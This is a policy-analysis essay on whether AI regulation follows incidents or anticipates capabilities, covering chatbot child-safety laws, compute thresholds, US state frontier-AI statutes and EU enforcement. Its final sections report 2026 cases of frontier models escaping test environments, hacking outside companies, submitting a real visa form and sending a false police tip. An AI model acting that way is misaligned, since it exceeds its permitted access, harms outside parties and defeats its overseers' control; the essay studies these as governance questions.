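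On 14 August 2025, between the two lawsuits, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies before the end of the month. People were outraged partly because staff had written down and approved the rule, so it could not be dismissed as a malfunction.

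On 11 September the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The commissioners, all Republicans by then, approved the orders unanimously, four weeks after the Reuters report and sixteen days after the Raines sued. Three months later the same agency set aside its order against Rytr because nobody had shown enough harm.

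California went further and passed a law. State senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The bill had already passed the state senate when the Raines sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Under SB 243, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take measures to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

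These duties follow Garcia's allegations closely, so the content version of the claim fits well. The later events cannot have shaped the core of the bill, though they probably made it harder to oppose. Legislators also removed some provisions, including independent audits and limits on features that reward users for coming back, which led some child safety groups to withdraw their support.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Newsom wrote that he supported the aim but feared that such broad restrictions could amount to a ban on minors using these products.

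His fear had some basis, because no developer can currently guarantee that a language model will never produce certain content. Supporters could answer that a company that can't rule out such conversations shouldn't offer the product to children. The same legislature passed both bills in response to the same victims' cases. Newsom signed the one that set out what companies must do when a child is in danger, and vetoed the one that would have made access depend on what the chatbot was capable of doing.

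Two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a restriction SB 243 did not require. The company was already facing several lawsuits, which may have influenced the decision more than the new law did.

### Why the narrower proposals passed

After the FCC responded to the robocall by applying the 1991 act to AI voices, Klobuchar and others sought wider rules on AI in elections. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved bills to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates and to require labels on political advertisements made with AI. Neither became law before the election. In September the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules, saying that existing ones already applied. The FCC voted along party lines to propose that broadcasters disclose AI in political advertisements, but it never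 finished the rule.

A narrow remedy therefore looks important, partly because it makes agreement easier. Republicans and Democrats could both support removing a fake nude image of a 14-year-old, but they could not agree on who should judge whether a political advertisement was deceptive, because each side expected the other to misuse the power. The narrowness of the Take It Down Act thus helps explain the near-unanimous vote for it.

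Victims who could speak for themselves, or whose parents could speak for them, had more influence on legislatures than on regulators or ministers. Berry, Mani and Garcia explained the harm to lawmakers in person and made specific requests. The FCC, by contrast, acted for thousands of mostly unknown voters, and most of the people whom Grok's users digitally undressed also stayed anonymous.

Whether a legal text or power was already available best explains how quickly governments acted. The FCC needed 18 days to interpret a law from 1991, and British ministers needed about six weeks to bring an existing offence into force. The EU took eleven months to add a ban to a bill in progress. SB 243 took a year from the first lawsuit, and the Take It Down Act took nineteen months from the school cases. The order could partly reflect the fact that regulators and ministers generally act faster than legislatures.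 But the British case suggests that the earlier legal work mattered, because Parliament had already spent months on the offence and would otherwise have had to do that work after the scandal.

A famous victim, a narrow remedy and sponsors from both parties don't guarantee a law. The DEFIANCE Act had all three, and its text was finished within a week of the Taylor Swift deepfakes, but it stalled in the House in 2024. The Senate had to pass it again in January 2026, during the Grok scandal.

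## Rules adopted because of what AI might do

Between October 2022 and July 2026, American, British and European governments adopted measures aimed at frontier models, or at the chips that train them, before any such model had caused a disaster. These measures are the best evidence against the necessity version of the claim. Four of them are statutes, so they also test the narrower claim that legislatures do not pass laws without an incident, which the recombinant DNA case did not refute.

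### Export controls on chips

The earliest measure came in October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department argued that China could use such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It already had the power to impose these restrictions under export control law.

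The decision to impose chip controls rested on an argument about AI capabilities, and neither an AI incident nor the excitement about ChatGPT can explain it. But officials feared a stronger Chinese military, not an AI system that its developer could not control, so someone who doubts that fears of catastrophe move governments can reasonably discount this case. The controls do show that officials will impose a costly restriction on a large industry because of a forecast, at least when the forecast is about a rival power.

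### The 2023 executive order and its threshold

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Much of it dealt with familiar problems such as discrimination, fraud and privacy, but it also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

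The order described the models of concern by abilities such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control. Its reporting duty provisionally applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level, so the duty cannot have been a response to harm by the models it covered. The attention around ChatGPT probably explains why the White House acted in 2023 rather than later.

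An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model from its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens, which are the words and pieces of words it learns from:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is approximately the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Using a parameter to make a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more operations.

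Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well under half the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* equates that threshold with a model of roughly a trillion parameters, which is right if the developer trains it on about 17 trillion tokens.

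Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, without anyone having to agree on how dangerous the model will be. But it is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less computing, and a small model specialised in biology could be riskier than a large chatbot. The order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

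Companies began reporting in early 2024. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* treats the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation. Another rule, issued in Biden's last week in office, would have put export controls on some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

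### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. On 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The open letter on the risk of extinction appeared between the meeting and the announcement, and probably helped bring about the summit.

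At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a nonbinding declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Britain and the United States also each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks.

The British and American AI safety institutes are among the clearest results of capability arguments, because no earlier incident could have prompted them. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model, so both depended on agreements with developers. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

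At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. California later turned much of this into law.

### The late chapter of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use, so it had no obvious place for models that can be used for almost anything. National governments had started to address this before ChatGPT launched. Their common position, agreed on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, mainly covered the use of general-purpose systems for high-risk tasks. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In December, negotiators agreed on a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models, after France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

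The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission and can contest the presumption. Unless it succeeds, it must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and its preamble mentions weapons, cyberattacks and models that make copies of themselves.

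ChatGPT's popularity affected the timing of this chapter. Without it, Parliament would probably have accepted something closer to the governments' text. Capability arguments shaped the chapter's content. Italy's block on ChatGPT came while Parliament was drafting its version and may have added urgency. However, the systemic-risk duties have little to do with the faults the Italian authority found.

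The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when those powers began.

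### California's two attempts

California's record is the easiest to interpret because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice to regulate AI developers. The legislature passed his first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to yearly independent audits. The state attorney general could also have held developers liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

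Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. It also objected to strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Still, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and called for rules based on an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

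Newsom also said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI. In California that month, bills on ordinary harms were more successful than bills on catastrophic ones.

To get that analysis, the governor appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and to loss of control had grown since the group's March draft, and pointed to "concerning capability jumps" in the companies' own test results. Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, a smaller bill that until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the new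 provisions to the group's recommendations and describes them as codifying promises that leading developers had already made.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The legislature's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mention "advances in AI model capabilities" and concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but no incident.

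The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic capabilities and what they do when they find them. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

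According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, duties before training and independent audits. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. Penalties under SB 1047 could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 capped them at $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the main duties. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

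Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, complaining mainly that it covered only the largest models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, although it requires a yearly review of its definitions. The two bills differ far more in what they require of companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent harm and made them liable for it, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and follow safety plans similar to those the leading companies already had.

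### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result narrower and less punitive.

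Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced most of the bill with text modelled on California's law, dropped the ban on deployment and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Some provisions are still stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

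Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In remarks quoted by the Daily Herald, Pritzker said he acted because Congress and the president had failed to pass anything similar. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

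Those yearly audits by an independent third party are the main addition. California dropped them in 2025, and New York does not require them either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including following its own framework, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

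A federal challenge could still overturn all three state laws. Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers expected California's and New York's to be prime targets.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. In the company's own tests the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, one of which had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software first.

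Officials reacted the same day, 7 April, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of five large banks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to warn the banks of "possible future risks" from Mythos and similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting in a television interview. The officials acted on a description of what the model could do, and nobody had reported an attack with it. But Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out that the meeting produced no rule, written record or public statement, so the banks left without knowing what the warning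 obliged them to do.

Within a month the White House was considering measures of a kind it had previously dismissed. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 6 May Hassett said in an interview that new models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release (Claims Journal, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The White House retreated almost at once, according to Bailey's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026). A later draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation.

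*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order that Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure the danger more directly than counting operations does, but they can be run only once a model exists, and outsiders cannot check the results. The order also rules out using the section on this arrangement to create mandatory licensing.

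The order mentions "advanced AI capabilities" but not Mythos or any incident. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes Mythos as part of the motivation, and the timing strongly supports this. The administration had revoked its predecessor's testing rules, but it brought back a voluntary version within two months of learning what Mythos could do. The European Commission also reacted, and by 1 June it had an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

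Ten days after signing the order, the administration went much further when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently told officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, which foreign adversaries might exploit. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

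A government restricted a leading AI product for 18 days because of what someone might do with it, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that only ordinary incidents get products blocked. Its motives are contested because Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, though allies of the administration denied a connection. Like the chip controls of 2022, the directive used export law, which lets officials act on a suspected threat to national security without showing that anyone has suffered harm. Officials had no comparable power to stop Americans from using the same models.

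The voluntary framework was finished in August, but the White House had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework is hardly voluntary if companies feel unable to refuse, but outsiders cannot judge this while its terms are secret.

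### What a duty is worth before harm

These cases contradict the claim that AI rules are adopted only after an incident, and also the narrower claim that this is true of statutes. ChatGPT's launch often explains the timing of rules adopted after 2022, but the launch of a popular product is not an incident, and it alarmed officials because of what later models might be able to do.

Outside export law, fears about what AI might do have mostly led to duties to disclose, test and report. None of the three state laws lets an official stop a release just because a model looks dangerous. Stronger provisions tended to disappear before the rules were adopted, including the liability and shutdown provisions in California, the ban on risky deployment in New York and the 90-day review in Washington. The Biden order's reporting duties lasted about fifteen months.

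Supporters of these laws can reply that having even a modest duty in force before anyone is hurt is the result that matters. When a disaster comes, officials can use only the powers they already have, as the FDA found in 1937. A standing duty also gives them something definite to enforce, as the crash-reporting order did against Cruise. Similarly, under SB 53, a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it has broken the law even if nothing went wrong. Legislators can also build on a law once it exists, as Illinois did by restoring the audits that California had given up.

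This reply is persuasive about having some law, but less so about these particular laws. Each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for danger, so it can comply fully with a poor plan. The start dates are a more immediate weakness. When two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only one of the four statutes, California's, was fully in force. New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect, and the EU's AI Office was still days away from being able to enforce its rules.

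## How governments responded when frontier models broke into outside systems

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was one of several. Over the next few months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged that their models had acted on systems outside the companies without anyone telling them to. The reported lasting damage was small, which makes these incidents a useful test of the claim that governments respond only to visible harm. Officials no longer had to rely on forecasts of what a model might do, but unlike after the Cruise collision or the school deepfakes, they had no injured person to point to. If the claim is right, governments should have done very little.

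In fact they did a good deal within five months, though almost none of it created a new legal duty.

### Who disclosed what, and when

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools, had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both firms told the European Commission before they told the public.

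Later disclosures were slower. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a Google Gemini model that hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds two incidents at Anthropic. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

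| Incident | How people outside the company learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI told the Commission, then the public in the same month |
| Claude models enter three companies' systems | Anthropic told the Commission, then the public on 30 July |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general public inbox of the Australian government a month after discovering the breach |
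| Gemini hacks three companies | Google told the public after nearly two months, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
| Anthropic model submits 20 incomplete visa applications (May and August) | Anthropic reported it to the US government and disclosed it in October |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to police (July) | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October |

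The delays had different causes. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but wanted to finish its own investigation before reporting it. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic didn't know that anything had happened for most of the delay. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have helped Australia, but it would have done little for the Philadelphia police, who complained that the tip took roughly two months to detect and report.

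In most of these cases the company also chose when the public would find out. This differs greatly from Birkland's focusing event, which officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. Some companies published a lot once they decided to disclose an incident. OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let an outside organisation investigate it, and Anthropic published a report on its own incidents.

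### What the EU obliges developers to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

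DLA Piper (2025) sets out the act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

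The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit any of these categories. It did not kill or injure anyone, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nobody has shown serious harm to property. The fundamental rights category offers the best argument for coverage, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and an intrusion could expose personal data. But Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents exposed none. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding, so a company could dispute that reading in court.

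OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The Commission tells developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance makes reporting less risky in doubtful cases, but it does little to persuade a company that would prefer to say nothing.

The act also requires the developers of these models to address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks, and a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is an example of both. Developers must therefore work to prevent such an event, but the act arguably does not require them to report one that ends without serious harm.

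### Why California's threshold was not met

California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

In the first kind of incident, someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves the possibility that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. In the third, the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. In the fourth, the only kind that requires no harm, a model deceives its developer to get round controls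 or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's wording. The first three kinds of incident require injury or damage on a scale that the breach did not approach. For the fourth, officials would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, beyond just escaping a test environment, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially risen. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

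State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. He has a good case on this point, because SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill listed a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested as one way this could happen. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the breach did not raise the risk of a mass-casualty event, but the dispute would have been about that risk rather than whether anyone was hurt.

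New York's and Illinois's laws will not close the gap when they take effect, because they use essentially the same definition as California's. Their shorter 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents the laws cover.

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report a breakout. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is no substitute because prosecutors must prove that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If the agent acted by itself, it is hard to say which person had that intention.

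### The AI Office's requests for information

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The office had gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models three weeks earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in the week of the requests that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

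The reports that give an October date are specifically about OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission named no recipients in August. Virkkunen first named the two companies in an interview, which Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) summarised on 12 October. According to reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

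These accounts are compatible. Virkkunen said in August that the Commission was not writing to every developer about safety, because it was already in close contact with some of them, and its officials had been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic since July. So the first requests under the act went out on 24 August, and those prompted by the breaches most likely followed in October. The two companies may also have received a letter in August.

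The breaches probably did not cause the August requests, which came a few weeks later. Two years earlier, legislators had set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, and many of the letters dealt with copyright. The Commission's safety questions were also general, covering how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. A new enforcement team would probably have asked these questions even without the breaches, although Virkkunen's concern that an AI system might steal a model does sound like a response to recent events.

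The link between these incidents and the European Commission's actions is documented from October. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise on the AI Act. According to the Commission, the meeting covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

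All of these requests are binding. A company that ignores one receives a second and can then be fined. The AI Office can also require specific measures and, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, restrict a model's access to the European market.

On 31 July, two days before those powers began, a Commission official could say only that the two companies had briefed the Commission and that it would "see also if we need to follow up more formally". By mid-October the Commission was demanding answers from the same companies about the same breaches. The breaches had caused no new harm in the meantime, but the Commission now had the power to require answers.

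### Formal proceedings, and whether they would succeed

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, there were no formal proceedings.

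If the Commission opens a case, it may find that the AI Act does not cover the breaches at all, whether or not they meet the definition of a serious incident. The act exempts research activities, and both breaches happened while the companies were testing their models. Lawyers have argued since October that the exemption puts the incidents outside the act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

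That theory would let the Commission avoid arguing about whether the breach was reportable. The Commission would instead ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic had properly assessed and reduced the risk that a model would get out, which the act requires even if no one is hurt. But the theory is untested. The breaches also took place before 2 August. The developers' duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, and a court may have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct in that period.

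The breaches have also given the EU an argument for a global agreement on AI. Uuk summarises a *Financial Times* report that Brussels is renewing its push for one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Virkkunen has cited the Hugging Face breach as the kind of incident that crosses borders and is likely to happen again. But she told interviewers that the industry's warnings of catastrophe might be partly marketing, and she described the present risks as mainly cybersecurity risks.

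### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions a report from early August that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. At the end of September, President Trump instead released a weaker measure, an agreement with technology executives called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it and committed to four layers of controls and audits.

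The accord is voluntary and gives no agency a new power. It might gain some legal force indirectly, because the FTC could bring a deception claim against a company that advertises a commitment and doesn't keep it, but nobody has tested this. The breaches may have hastened the accord or led to the addition of audits, but the timing alone can't establish either. The accord came within a week of press coverage of the Medicare breach, but the administration had been working with developers on the dangers of frontier models since Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, and it had already signed an order on early access to models in June.

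Days later Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Of the American responses, this one has the best-documented cause, because it came within days of the disclosure and addressed the same problem.

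The task force used the word "must" but could not enforce it. It did not identify a law that obliged companies to comply, and Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly does. Companies may feel unable to refuse a White House that had used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. But political pressure does not specify what a company has to report or by when.

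The task force began to address this at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to Hoefer, it gave Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, the job of working out how laboratories should report breaches and other incidents to the government.

### The October guidance on control incidents and near misses

The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance on handling such incidents, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and a civilian body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed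 federal guidance so far on securing sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers test models.

Its most important contribution is to define a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so gets past the rules or safeguards its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition excludes anything the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do, such as when a hostile user tricks a model into misbehaving. Hoefer explains that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

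This definition does not require harm, or even an effect on anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach easily meets it, and so does the visa episode, in which nobody hacked anything and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. SB 53 would not require reporting either event to the state. The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the agencies.

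The ten practices follow the course of an incident. Developers should build technical controls, train staff to respond, watch for unexpected activity, and secure the monitoring systems themselves. When an incident occurs, they should collect and keep evidence, shut the activity down, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. They should then coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. After the Medicare breach, Australian officials waited a month for an email, a delay OpenAI would have prevented by following these last steps promptly.

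Hoefer sees a problem with relying on goodwill for candid reports. A report that records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew helps others prevent the next incident, but it is just as useful to someone suing the company. Without a legal duty to report, or some protection for those who do, a company's lawyers have reason to advise it to write less.

The guidance was probably in part a response to the summer's breaches, but NIST had held a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, before any of the breaches became public. More than 400 people took part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the work to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach. The FCC likewise had an open inquiry into AI voices before the fake Biden call.

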